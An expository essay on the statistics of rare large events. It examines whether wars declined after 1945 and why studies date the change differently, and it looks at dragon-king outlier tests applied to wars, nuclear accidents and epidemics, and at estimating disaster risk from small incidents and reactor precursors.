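The war in Ukraine raised the one-sided P value back above 0.05, and four years without another large war brought it below again. Another large war would raise it to about 0.075. The two-sided P value is still above 0.05, and repeating the test every year raises the false-alarm rate. The result also depends on the date used to divide the earlier period from the later one, which other studies place at 1950 or 1965.

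Spagat and colleagues used the broader Project Mars database to calculate how many new wars would keep the evidence of a decline from becoming significant. For wars in the top quarter by size, four between 2012 and 2031 would be enough, compared with five in the previous twenty years. In 2023 they judged that the war in Ukraine had almost certainly entered the top quarter already, but noted that one war could not reverse the overall pattern.

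The war in Ukraine does not end the run of years without a war the size of the Second World War, or the run without a direct war between great powers, since the states arming Ukraine have not joined the fighting. But it weakens part of the causal argument for a decline in war. Pinker gave a Russian invasion of Europe as an example of a war whose risk had probably fallen. He also cited the near-disappearance of territorial conquest as evidence that the peace was real, but Russia has since annexed Ukrainian territory.

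## Why do studies of the same wars find different break dates?

Studies of largely the same wars have dated a decline in war to 1945, 1946, 1947, 1950 and 1965. The dates differ partly because the studies measured different things. One measured the tail exponent, for example, and another measured deaths per person. Even if they had all measured the same thing, about 50 large wars are too few to date a moderate change to within several decades. Most of the studies also searched the record for the date with the greatest contrast between the wars before and after it, which makes a change look more certain than it is.

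### How each study reached its date

Clauset took his dividing line, the Second World War, from the debate over the long peace, where it had always been used. In a 2018 blog post, Nils Lid Hjort, a statistician at the University of Oslo, instead searched Clauset's 51 wars above the threshold for the date at which the tail exponent changed most clearly. He arrived at 7 February 1965, when an attack on Camp Holloway began the second phase of the Vietnam War.

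Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same list but modelled all 95 interstate wars, and the most likely date moved to 1950. Fagan and colleagues added civil, colonial and non-state wars and allowed any number of changes. They found two changes, in 1913 and 1946, in the raw death tolls from Correlates of War.

Two other studies found a decline only after dividing deaths by world population. In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) compared 1945 and 1950 as possible break dates and found much stronger evidence for a change at 1950. Van Weezel later scanned the years from 1859 to 1970 in *Decline of war or end of positive check?* and identified 1947 as the break date.

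| Study | Wars | What it compared | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Interstate | Sizes of wars | Second World War (assumed) |
| Hjort | Interstate, above 7,061 deaths | Tail exponent | 1965 |
| Nygård and colleagues | Interstate | Whole distribution of sizes | 1950 |
| Fagan and colleagues | All types | Whole distribution, any number of changes | 1913 and 1946 |
| Spagat and van Weezel | Interstate and civil | Share of wars above each size, per capita | 1950 (compared with 1945) |
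| *Decline of war or end of positive check?* | Interstate and civil | Share of wars above each size, per capita | 1947 |

The agreement on 1950 is weaker evidence than it looks. Spagat and van Weezel explain in *Has War Really Declined since World War 2?* (2018) that an early version of the Oslo study inspired them to try that date. They then checked every other year and found that 1950 gave the strongest result, but many of the wars they used were the same ones that had suggested that date.

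### The 1965 split

The log excess averages 2.219 for the 37 wars before Hjort's date and 1.077 for the 14 after it, so the estimated tail exponent rose from 0.45 to 0.93. If the change was real, the chance that a war above the threshold kills more than a million people in battle fell from about 11 percent to 1 percent.

Hjort reports P = 0.007 for the difference, using the F test, but recomputing the test gives a larger value. The ratio of the two averages is 2.06, and with the 37 earlier wars in the numerator, the F distribution has 74 and 28 degrees of freedom. The chance of a ratio at least that high is about 0.018, or 0.035 if the test allows for a change in either direction. Swapping the two degrees of freedom gives 0.007, which may explain the published figure.

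Even the corrected values assume that someone had named 1965 before looking at the death tolls. According to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* (Røsjø, 2018), Hjort and his doctoral student Céline Cunen identified that year from the data. Hjort had agreed to comment on a lecture by Clauset and had not planned to analyse the data, but he looked at them a few days before the event, and Cunen offered to run a change-point analysis. They soon saw that the contrast was clearest in 1965.

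Hjort also ran two tests that scan all the dates. The first is the cumulative sum D with its sign reversed. At the 1965 split, D is about 0.85, well below the cut-off of 1.35, and Hjort acknowledges that this test does not reject a constant exponent. The second gives some dates extra weight, chosen to help detect a change of this kind, and its P-value is 0.06. A more common scan takes the largest likelihood ratio over all dates that leave at least eight wars on each side.

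| Test of the change in 1965 | P value |
|---|---|
| F test, as published | 0.007 |
| F test, recomputed, one-sided | 0.018 |
| F test, recomputed, two-sided | 0.035 |
| Weighted scan, as published | 0.06 |
| Likelihood-ratio scan | Roughly 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Unweighted scan | About 0.46 |

The scans disagree because each is most sensitive to changes in a different part of the record. None of their results is significant at the 5 percent level, so the case for a break in 1965 depends on the F test, which is valid only for a date chosen in advance.

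Economists met the same problem in the 1980s, when they argued over whether US economic growth had changed after the Second World War. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, showed that the usual significance levels overstated the evidence for a break, because researchers had examined the data before choosing the break date. The problem is now called data-dredging bias, as in Hoga's (2022) *Quantifying the Data-Dredging Bias in Structural Break Tests*. In a record of 51 events whose exponent never changed, an analyst who picks the date with the greatest contrast and then applies an ordinary 5 percent test will report a change roughly 30 percent of the time.

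The uneven split also leaves the test with little power. Even with the date fixed in advance, comparing 37 wars with 14 would detect a 50 percent change in the exponent only about 25 percent of the time, and a doubling about 60 percent of the time. The estimated exponent has to rise by a factor of about 1.95 to be significant in a two-sided test. If the true rise was 50 percent, any significant estimate would therefore exaggerate it, and choosing the most striking date would exaggerate it further. The exponent may have risen after 1965, but probably by less than a factor of two.

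A single war can also change the result. The log excesses of the 14 later wars add up to only about 15, and a war with a million battle deaths has a log excess of 5. Moving one such war from the earlier group to the later one would lower the ratio from 2.06 to 1.6 and raise the one-sided P value to about 0.08. Hjort's date is the day one of the largest wars in the record began, so the result depends heavily on which group the analyst puts that war in.

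### How precisely wars can date a change

A standard approximation for change points puts the 95 percent confidence interval at about 11/(ln r)² events on either side of the estimated date, where r is the ratio of the two exponents. With Hjort's ratio of 2.06, that is 21 large wars. Only 14 large wars followed 1965, so the interval extends to the end of the record. At the average rate, 21 wars take about 75 years, so the interval starts well before the Second World War and includes every post-war date in the table. The approximation is rough for so few events, but Cunen also told Røsjø that the 1965 date was not "bomb-proof", and Hjort says that the confidence sets for it have to be very wide.

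The 1950 date is uncertain too. Nygård and his co-authors use a confidence curve, which shows the range of plausible dates at every level of confidence instead of only at 95 percent. Hjort told the university's research magazine Apollon that the Korean War was the best guess, but that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, 30 years later.

Hjort and Cunen are more confident that a change occurred than about its date. This can be reasonable, because the evidence for a change can be strong even when several dates fit almost equally well. For the tail exponent, however, the scans do not provide strong evidence of a change at any date.

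Fagan and colleagues checked their dates by simulation. They assumed that the changes in 1913 and 1946 were real, fitted a power law to each of the three periods, and generated artificial records. Their methods typically found one change between 1910 and 1916 and another between 1944 and 1950. So their 1946 date is compatible with 1945 and 1950, but not with 1965.

### The tail or the whole distribution

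The same Oslo statisticians' estimate of the break date moved from 1965 to 1950 when they modelled all the wars instead of only the largest. The two approaches can disagree even about a single date. After 1945, the typical war seems to have become less than half as deadly, while the tail barely changed. Hjort divided all 95 wars at 1945 and fitted a curve to each group, and the median war in the fitted curves killed 11,808 people before that date and 5,330 after it. Spagat and van Weezel fitted power laws to interstate wars before and after 1945 and found tail exponents of 0.54 and 0.55.

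The evidence that the median fell is modest. Hjort prefers separate curves for the two periods because they score better on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. A model with two extra parameters scores better on that criterion whenever the P value is below about 0.14.

A change in the whole distribution may therefore come from ordinary wars and need not make giant wars less likely. Nygård told Apollon that wars after Korea killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it. That comparison depends mostly on a few enormous wars, so it is little help in judging the tail.

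### One change or several

Hjort's method allows only one change, so it treats everything before the chosen date as a single period. Break dates of 1913 and 1946 instead separate an unusually violent period from calmer ones before and after it. Fagan and colleagues say that this supports the long peace, but through an argument for a "great violence" before it. If the years since 1946 resemble the nineteenth century, the decline from the period of the world wars is real, but it is a return to an earlier pattern.

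The choice of earlier period also matters when the analyst counts wars instead of measuring their size. Using Project Mars data, Spagat and colleagues compared the number of conventional wars after 1950 with the numbers predicted by two earlier rates. The nineteenth-century rate gives a P value below 0.0001, while the rate for 1900 to 1950 gives 0.07. Wars had already become less frequent before 1950, so merging the two earlier periods counts part of that earlier decline as a change at 1950.

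### The dataset, the size cut-off and world population

Fagan and colleagues repeated their search on Kristian Gleditsch's list of wars, which revises Correlates of War to include more states outside Europe. The two methods they combine gave no common date for raw death tolls, but both gave 1994 for deaths per capita. In the per-capita version of Correlates of War, the candidates were 1883, 1912, 1952, 1956 and 1994, and they suspect that a sharp change in population growth in the 1950s produced one of the post-war dates. They found no change in wars between non-state groups.

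Dividing death tolls by a growing world population makes a decline easier to find. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, the estimated probability of a decline, averaged over war sizes, never rises above 0.37 with raw deaths. With deaths per capita, it exceeds 0.66 for every break year from 1940 onwards. It is highest for 1947, but nearly as high for the neighbouring years.

The size cut-off can matter as much as the date. Spagat and van Weezel calculated P values for every cut-off below 50 battle deaths per 100,000 people. When the data are split at 1945, the P value falls below 0.2 at some cut-offs, then rises above 0.8 once the cut-off is low enough to include the wars in Korea, Vietnam, Iran and Iraq, and South Sudan, which all began after 1945.

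Moving the dividing line from 1945 to 1950 puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War into the earlier period. Only four wars in the data killed more than 50 people per 100,000: the two world wars, the American Civil War and the Chinese Civil War. With the line at 1945, three of the 362 earlier wars and one of the 212 later ones are that large, and the P value is about 0.47. With the line at 1950, all four are in the earlier period, and the P value falls to about 0.12, almost entirely because the Chinese Civil War has moved.

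Spagat and van Weezel also tested how much their other choices mattered. Switching from Correlates of War to Gleditsch's list made little difference. Leaving out civil wars made the results much weaker, and they wrote that without the population adjustment "we get nowhere".

An analyst who can choose between two datasets, two dates, raw or per-capita deaths, and all wars or only interstate ones has 16 tests to pick from before choosing a size cut-off. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 56 percent. The true figure is lower because the tests share many of the same wars, but it is still well above 5 percent. Reporting every version lets readers see whether the result depends on a favourable choice. Spagat and colleagues report results for every minimum size, with high and low estimates of deaths and with and without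 the population adjustment. They also provide an online tool for changing the dividing dates.

### Can history supply the date?

A date with independent historical support is not arbitrary, even if a statistical search also picks it. If historians had identified 1950 as a turning point before anyone analysed the death tolls, an ordinary test at that date would need no correction for the search.

Spagat and colleagues make this case for 1950. In 1980, the political scientist Robert Jervis listed seven features of the height of the Cold War and argued that five of them appeared only after the Korean War began. Several historians made similar arguments in the 1970s and 1980s, and Samuel Wells reached much the same conclusion in 2019 with access to far more archives. Most of this work is decades older than the change-point studies, so their results cannot have influenced it. The work also gives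 a reason to count the Korean War in the earlier period, since that war's toll taught the superpowers to limit their wars.

But the history gives no clear reason to expect smaller wars. Jervis dated high defence budgets, large armies in Europe and worldwide anti-communist commitments to the Korean War, and these could as easily have led to larger wars. Spagat and colleagues accept that the arms race was aggressive, but describe the change as a move to more restrained competition. They reached this interpretation after the statistical studies had pointed to 1950.

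Other break dates also have plausible historical explanations. When 1965 was the leading candidate, Hjort suggested to Røsjø that the peace movement had made it harder for the United States and its allies to start wars. Nygård called the date very plausible, because Vietnam was the first television war. Two years later, Hjort and Nygård co-wrote the paper that preferred 1950. Fagan and colleagues warn that looking for change points to support a hypothesis creates a real danger of bias, and they chose not to impose any historical dates on their data. They also warn against accepting only changes that someone can explain, because that would favour studies that find no change.

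A simple but fairly severe correction is to multiply the P value by the number of dates that historians could have defended equally well. Five is a reasonable guess: 1945, 1950, 1965, the end of the Vietnam War and the end of the Cold War. For the number of conventional wars of all sizes in Project Mars, this raises the binomial P value at 1950 from about 0.0005 to 0.0025, which is still strong evidence that wars became less frequent. For wars above the median size, it raises the P value from about 0.06 to 0.3, so the evidence that these larger wars became less frequent does not survive the correction.

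### Testing a date on other wars

Another remedy is to choose the date using one set of wars and test it on a different set. Nygård and his co-authors found the 1950 break using interstate wars alone, so civil wars could provide a partly independent test. According to Apollon, the Oslo statisticians planned to apply their method to both kinds of war. Pooling them would reuse the wars that suggested the date, so the civil wars would have to be tested separately. A negative result would still not rule out a 1950 break in interstate wars, because the size of civil wars may depend on different causes.

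Future wars would be a fairer test of a break date, since nobody could have used them to choose it. If the exponent rose from 0.45 to 0.93, an analyst comparing new wars with the 37 before Hjort's date would need about 25 new wars above the threshold to reach 80 percent power. That would take roughly 90 years at the historical rate. If the exponent rose by only 50 percent, the analyst would need at least 48 wars from before the change, so with only 37, no number of new wars would be enough.

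## Can one enormous event show that the tail has changed?

If the tail is as heavy as that of wars, one enormous event can almost never show that it has changed. With an exponent of 0.53, the largest war would have to be about 285 times as large as the second largest to stand out at the 5 percent level. Even a clear outlier would show only that one event does not fit the distribution of the others. The mechanism behind it may be new, or it may have existed all along and rarely operated.

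### Sornette's dragon-kings

*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) proposes that the largest events in many systems do not belong to the power law that fits the smaller ones. Sornette calls these events dragon-kings, because a king can be far richer than the distribution of his subjects' wealth would predict, and a dragon is a different kind of animal.

In an ordinary power law, the same process produces earthquakes of every size. A great earthquake starts like a small one but keeps growing, so nothing in its early stages sets it apart. Sornette argues that dragon-kings arise differently, when positive feedback takes over for a time, often near a tipping point. If he is right, their build-up might be visible in advance.

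The clearest example is a material under stress, whose small cracks give off bursts of sound with energies that follow a power law. Then one crack runs through the whole sample and releases many times more energy than any earlier burst. Sornette makes a similar case for stock markets. The Nasdaq falls by 10 percent in a day about once every four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily losses were independent, three such days in a row would occur about once in four million years, yet many crashes of that size have happened in recent decades. He concludes that during a crash, losses make further losses more likely.

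Wars are not among his examples. He lists them as an ordinary power law, with an exponent of about 0.4.

### The largest event against the second largest

Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, ask how to tell a dragon-king from the deviations found in any random sample. The simplest way is to compare the two largest events.

Log excesses follow an exponential distribution, which has no memory. Among events that exceed any given level, the log of the amount by which they exceed it always averages 1/a. If that level is the size of the second-largest event, only the largest is above it, so

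P(X₁/X₂ > R) = e^(−a ln R) = R^(−a)

The probability doesn't depend on the number of events, because a longer record tends to raise both sizes by the same factor. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives R = 20^(1/a). The last column below is for a case in which some mechanism made the largest event ten times as large as it would otherwise have been.

| Tail exponent | Ratio needed for P = 0.05 | Chance of detecting a tenfold amplification |
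|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,800 | 13% |
| 0.53 | 285 | 17% |
| 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 100% |

The Correlates of War list records 16.6 million battle deaths in the Second World War and about 8.6 million in the First, a ratio of 1.9. A power law with an exponent of 0.53 produces a ratio at least that large 70 percent of the time. To reach P = 0.05, the Second World War would have had to kill about 2.4 billion people in battle, more than the world's population at the time.

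The two world wars could both be outliers, and comparing them with each other would not show it. By the same argument, the k-th largest event is at least R times as large as the next one with probability R^(−ka). The third-largest war on the list, between Iran and Iraq, killed about 1.25 million people. The First World War was about seven times as large, which gives a P value of 0.13 with k = 2.

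The Second World War was also not surprisingly large for the biggest of Clauset's 51 wars. With his estimated exponent, the largest of 51 wars would be at least that big 57 percent of the time. Leaving the war out of the estimate lowers this only to about 46 percent.

### Several suspects at once

*Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2011) extends the comparison to any number of suspect events. The test sorts the events from largest to smallest, takes the log of the ratio between each event and the next, and multiplies the k-th of these gaps by k. It then divides the average of the first r weighted gaps by the average of the rest. Under a power law, every weighted gap has mean 1/a, and the test ratio follows an F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom.

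The exponent is now estimated from the other events, so the test must also account for the uncertainty in that estimate. For a single suspected event and an estimated exponent of 0.53, the required ratio rises from 285 to about 340 with 51 events and about 820 with ten. Testing the two World Wars together gives a P value of about 0.3.

Pisarenko and Sornette applied the test to cities, accepting any P value below 0.10 as evidence. London met that threshold, but only when they compared its gap with at least five others. A second test, which measures how far each city lies from the fitted power law, gave London a P value of 0.098. The two tests disagreed for Moscow and St Petersburg, and they concede that a lognormal might fit Russian cities better, in which case the first test would not apply.

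A true outlier can also hide another outlier, which is called masking, or make ordinary events near it look like outliers, which is called swamping. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, give the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 as an example of masking. An earlier analysis compared the crash with the next-largest loss and found nothing unusual, but the loss of 13 October 1989 was nearly as large after adjustment for volatility. When Wheatley and Sornette tested the six largest losses together, they obtained P = 0.04, although they chose the number six after looking at a plot.

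They also simulated three ways of finding an unknown number of outliers. An inward test starts with the largest event and works down until it reaches one that looks ordinary. An outward test starts further down, setting aside everything larger, and works up until it finds an outlier. The third method fits a mixture of an exponential distribution and a separate bump of very large events. With 50 log sizes and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the methods reported outliers this often:

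| Simulated outliers | Inward | Outward | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| One, far from the rest | 64% | 30% | 9% |
| Five, close together | 4% | 91% | 95% |
| Five, spread out | 95% | 96% | 63% |

Because of masking, the inward test was less likely to flag anything when there were five clustered outliers than when there were none. The outward test had the opposite problem, typically flagging about six ordinary events when it gave a false alarm. No method does well in every case, so an analyst has to guess what the outliers look like before choosing a test.

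The single outlier in these simulations had a log excess seven times the average, which for Clauset's wars would mean a war with 3.8 billion battle deaths. The best of the three methods still missed it about a third of the time.

### Nuclear accidents

The most ambitious use of these tests is on nuclear accidents. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 that caused at least one death or $50,000 of damage. Their main measure of severity is cost, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output and $6 million for each death. They also use the official International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs to 7, but only 72 of the accidents have a score. Their third measure, a logarithmic scale of the radiation released, is available for 33.

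They found that accidents costing over $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s, and dropped markedly after Chernobyl in 1986. The published version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), estimates the rate since then at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one accident a year worldwide. But Rose and Sweeting (2016) found little or no sign of learning from past accidents, depending on which database they used.

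The claimed change in the tail came earlier, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The median cost fell from $283 million in the 44 accidents before 1980 to $77 million in the 59 after it, but the tail became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. A test of whether the two groups share one distribution gave P = 0.015, although the dividing date came from a plot of the same data, and the previous section describes the consequences of choosing a date that way. In a companion paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) suggest that past reforms "apparently spawned" the dragon-kings. Chernobyl is one of their two main examples, and it is hard to see how reforms prompted by an American accident could have caused the failure of a Soviet reactor with its own design flaws.

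The accident study also identifies outliers beyond this heavy tail, in both radiation and cost. Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym (a 1957 explosion at a Soviet weapons site) cluster between 7.3 and 8.0 on the radiation scale, and the next accident is at 5.2. For the top 15 accidents, the mixture test gives P = 0.04 in the accident study and 0.01 in Wheatley and Sornette, although the parameter estimates are identical. With the top 20, P rises to 0.06. Pisarenko and Sornette's test gives 0.13 for the top 15 and 0.33 for the top 20. In simulated samples of 15 without outliers, the mixture test gave false alarms 16 percent of the time instead of 10.

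The three cost outliers are Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan, for which the accident study reports P values of around 0.1. The cost estimates have since changed a great deal. Hakner (2016), *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, lists the revised figures that accompanied publication. Two of the three researchers and other colleagues later replaced the database with one they described as much higher in quality, in Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*.

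| Accident | Cost in 2015 version ($bn) | 2016 list ($bn) | 2018 database ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | 166 | 166 | 244–415 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 32 | 259 | 213–356 |
| Tsuruga, 1995 | 15.5 | 15.5 | Not among accidents above 5 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2.8 | 11 | 110–225 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | Under 1.4 | 1 or less | 32–54 |

These revisions affect the result more than the choice of test does. The accident study fitted an exponent of 0.61 to the smaller accidents, and with that exponent the three outliers have a joint P value of about 0.09. Changing only Chernobyl's cost to the 2016 figure lowers the P value to about 0.03.

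The new cost estimates also weaken the claim that the tail became heavier after 1979. Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire belong to the earlier period, and with the 2018 figures that period has a heavy tail too. Most of the new estimate for Three Mile Island is for safety improvements at other plants, which one could reasonably leave out. Without them, the estimate is about $10–25 billion, still several times the original.

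The 2015 data also mix civilian and military sites. The fourth most expensive accident listed happened at Rocky Flats, an American weapons plant. The 2018 paper calls it "improper and misleading" to include weapons and experimental facilities when counting core damage at commercial plants. By that standard, Kyshtym does not belong in the radiation cluster. Three Mile Island's place there is also doubtful. Its score implies a release about 80 percent as large as Chernobyl's, but the 2018 paper puts its health and public costs at $0.1 billion, compared with $176–283 billion for Chernobyl.

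### From an outlier to a new mechanism

An outlier test compares an event with a fitted distribution, so a poor fit can make an ordinary event look like an outlier. Wheatley and Sornette generated samples of 30 events, with no outliers, from a distribution with a moderately heavier tail than the one their tests assume. The tests reported outliers in 30 to 50 percent of samples instead of 10 percent. A formal check of the assumed distribution would have missed the mismatch about half the time.

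The choice of fitted range can reverse the conclusion. When Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette pooled accidents from all years, they estimated an exponent of 0.27 for costs between $20 million and $800 million, and 0.87 above that. The largest accidents were therefore rarer than expected from the smaller ones, which is the opposite of a dragon-king pattern. A lognormal fitted almost as well. For accidents since 1980, they estimated 0.55 below $1.1 billion and 0.4 above it, but the 0.4 comes from five accidents and has a standard error of 0.19.

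Analysts also tend to choose which events to test after seeing how large they are. About one in twenty wars above Clauset's threshold should cause at least two million deaths, 285 times the threshold. If someone had picked a particular war before it began, a toll that high would have been significant at the 5 percent level. But among 51 wars, two or three should be that large even if the tail has not changed, and two were. Analysts can also choose how many events to test. If they test the top one, two, three, four and five events and keep the most significant result, the false-alarm rate at the 10 percent level is about 22 percent, even if the exponent is known. Wheatley and Sornette try to limit such problems by requiring significant results over a run of sample sizes.

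Their study of epidemics shows how a search for outliers can go wrong. To 167 outbreaks since 1960 that each killed between 300 and 10,000 people, they added the 1947 cholera outbreak in Egypt, which killed 10,276. They report P = 0.002 for the cholera outbreak, which cannot be right. The sample starts at 300 deaths, so the cholera outbreak was at most 34 times as large as the next one, and with their exponent of 1.05 the P value cannot be much below 0.02. A power law with that exponent would produce about four outbreaks at least this large in a sample of 168.

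The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed about 50 million people, lies far beyond their fit. But their main source left out most pandemics that spanned several countries, or counted only national deaths, and they added the great influenza pandemics separately. The fit therefore mostly describes local outbreaks.

Mixing two kinds of event can produce apparent outliers even when each kind follows its own unchanging power law. Suppose 90 percent of events above the threshold have an exponent of 1.5 and the other 10 percent have an exponent of 0.5. The chance of exceeding s times the threshold is

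0.9 s^(−1.5) + 0.1 s^(−0.5)

Most events larger than nine times the threshold are of the heavy-tailed kind, as are 99 percent of those larger than 1,000 times the threshold. An analyst who fitted one power law to the many smaller events would see the largest ones as anomalies.

A limit on size can also make large events bunch together. A reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it contains, so severe accidents at large reactors could cluster near the top of the scale without any runaway feedback.

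Even a real outlier may not come from the mechanism Sornette proposes. Wheatley and Sornette looked for outliers among rapid falls in 11 stock-index futures and found them in eight. For five European indices, the largest came on the day of the London bombings in July 2005, an outside shock. For the American ones, it was the "flash crash" of May 2010, which they attribute to trades triggering further trades. The test therefore flagged both external shocks and falls that fed on themselves. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, again report a dragon-king regime for nuclear accidents, but attribute 95 percent of the risk to external factors. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, are optimistic about the evidence overall but call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce.

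### What physical evidence can settle

We can see that a sample of material has broken in two without an outlier test, and investigators can likewise establish whether a reactor core melted and whether radioactive material escaped. The 2018 database counts five seriously damaged cores at commercial plants: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. Chernobyl had no comparable structure, and that difference explains better than any fitted curve why its off-site costs were more than a thousand times as high.

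Comparison with a nearby plant helps to show where the Fukushima accident escalated. The same tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres to the south, but one external power line survived there, and the operators avoided an accident through skilful management.

Wheatley and Sornette describe how crowded army camps and troop ships spread the 1918 pandemic virus while wartime governments suppressed news of it. This is good evidence of amplification whatever the P value, but it does not show that amplification on this scale had never happened before.

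Physical evidence shows a change most directly when the mechanism could not have existed earlier. Reactor meltdowns, for example, became possible only once reactors were built, so the range of possible accidents widened at a known date, even though the largest occurred decades later. How often the new mechanism will operate still has to be estimated statistically, and one event gives a very imprecise estimate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of such events in a period as long as the record runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the average gap between them could be 40 times as long as the record or less than a fifth of it.

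## What can smaller incidents and near misses say about the largest events?

If a single power law with a tail exponent of 1 covers the whole range of sizes, a hundred incidents above a threshold are enough to estimate, to within a factor of about four, the chance that an incident exceeds a thousand times that threshold. If the exponent changes between the small events and the large ones, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of thousands, and the change may not be detectable from the small events. Near misses help mainly when there is separate evidence of how often the remaining safeguards fail.

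### The error of an extrapolation

Small events are appealing because there are so many of them. With an exponent of 1, only one event in a thousand is at least 1,000 times the threshold, so a record of 100 events will probably contain none. But all 100 help to estimate the exponent, and the exponent gives the chance p that an event exceeds any multiple M of the threshold:

ln p = −a ln M

The estimated exponent has a standard error of a/√n. Multiplying by ln M gives the standard error of ln p:

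a ln M / √n

With a = 1, n = 100 and M = 1,000, the standard error is 0.69 on the natural log scale. The 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is a factor of 3.9, so an estimate of 1 in 1,000 has a range from 1 in 3,900 to 1 in 260. An analyst who counted only the giant events would need about 2,100 events above the threshold to reach the same precision.

Since a ln M equals −ln p, the error depends only on the number of events and on how rare the large event is. The table shows the factor by which the estimate is multiplied and divided to get the 95 percent range.

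| Chance to be estimated | 50 events | 100 events | 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 in a million | 46 | 15 | 2.4 |

Based on Clauset's 51 large wars, a war above the threshold has an estimated 1.6 percent chance of being as large as the Second World War, with a range from 0.5 to 5 percent. If one war above the threshold occurs every three and a half years, the average gap between wars as large as the Second World War could be from 70 to 670 years.

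Extrapolating uses the same estimates of the exponent as the tests in earlier sections, so it needs just as many events to detect a change in the tail.

### When one exponent does not fit all sizes

The formula accounts only for random error. It assumes that the same mechanism produces events of every size, that no barrier or size limit lies between small events and large ones, and that reporting is consistent.

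Richardson's data on deadly quarrels violate the first assumption. According to Fagan and colleagues, he needed two power laws, one for quarrels ranging from murders to those with about 1,000 deaths and another for anything larger. Their tail exponents are about 1.4 and 0.5. Suppose an analyst fitted one exponent to 10,000 quarrels that each killed at least ten people. Nearly all would have killed fewer than 1,000, so the estimate would be about 1.4. The formula would imply that the estimated chance of a war with ten million deaths was accurate to within a factor of 1.5, but the true chance would be nearly 4,000 times the estimate. It is not surprising that murders are a poor guide to large wars, because one person can commit a murder, while a large war takes organisations that can recruit and supply armies.

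Safeguards cause errors in the other direction. If a safeguard stops 99 percent of the incidents that reach 100 times the threshold, events 1,000 times the threshold are a hundred times rarer than one would estimate from the smaller incidents. If the safeguard decays until it stops only 90 percent, those events become ten times as common, but incidents below 100 times the threshold don't change, so someone monitoring only those would miss the decay.

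If a record is missing small events, the estimated exponent will be too low, and extrapolating to the largest events magnifies the error. For example, if the true exponent is 1 and the record lacks half of the events between one and two times the threshold, the extrapolated chance that a recorded event is at least 1,000 times the threshold is 2.7 times the true value.

For the largest wars, it can be unclear what to count. Fagan and colleagues give the example of the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China. A common estimate is about 20 million deaths, and one account mentions 70 million. Correlates of War lists about 111,000 battle deaths for the second phase of the war and no figure for the first. An analyst who mixed battle deaths for small wars with total deaths for large ones would find a tail that is much too heavy.

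### Reactor accidents that stopped short

A near miss does little or no harm, so its size can't be used to estimate the tail. It is more useful to ask how many more things would have had to go wrong to cause a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to answer this for decades. A review committee recommended studying such events in 1978, and the NRC set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

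The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the method. Analysts take a model of the plant that includes the ways its safety systems can fail, and change it to match what happened. They then estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, allowing for any repairs the crew could have made in time. The result is the conditional core damage probability. If a fault was found before anything triggered an emergency, analysts instead calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, although the threshold is higher for some emergencies. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

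The calculation mainly consists of multiplying probabilities. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* works through an example in which a reactor's steam system loses its normal water supply. The path to core damage has five steps, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.26, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.28, which multiply to about 0.3 percent. Each probability has to be conditional on the failures before it. If the fourth and fifth safeguards shared a power supply and always failed together, the last factor would be 1 instead of 0.28, and the product would be almost 1 percent.

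One of the most serious precursors happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in June 1985. The reactor lost its main feedwater, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply to both steam generators, and a relief valve failed to close properly. Operators blocked the valve's line and restored the emergency supply by hand. The NRC estimated the chance of core damage at 1 in 100.

### From precursors to an accident rate

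Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of core damage accidents, and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rate. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, do this for American reactors. They find that the rate was high before Three Mile Island and fell by a factor of about 100 afterwards, which they attribute to retrofits and lessons from the accident. Counting accidents could not have revealed this drop, because only one of the five damaged cores on their worldwide list was American.

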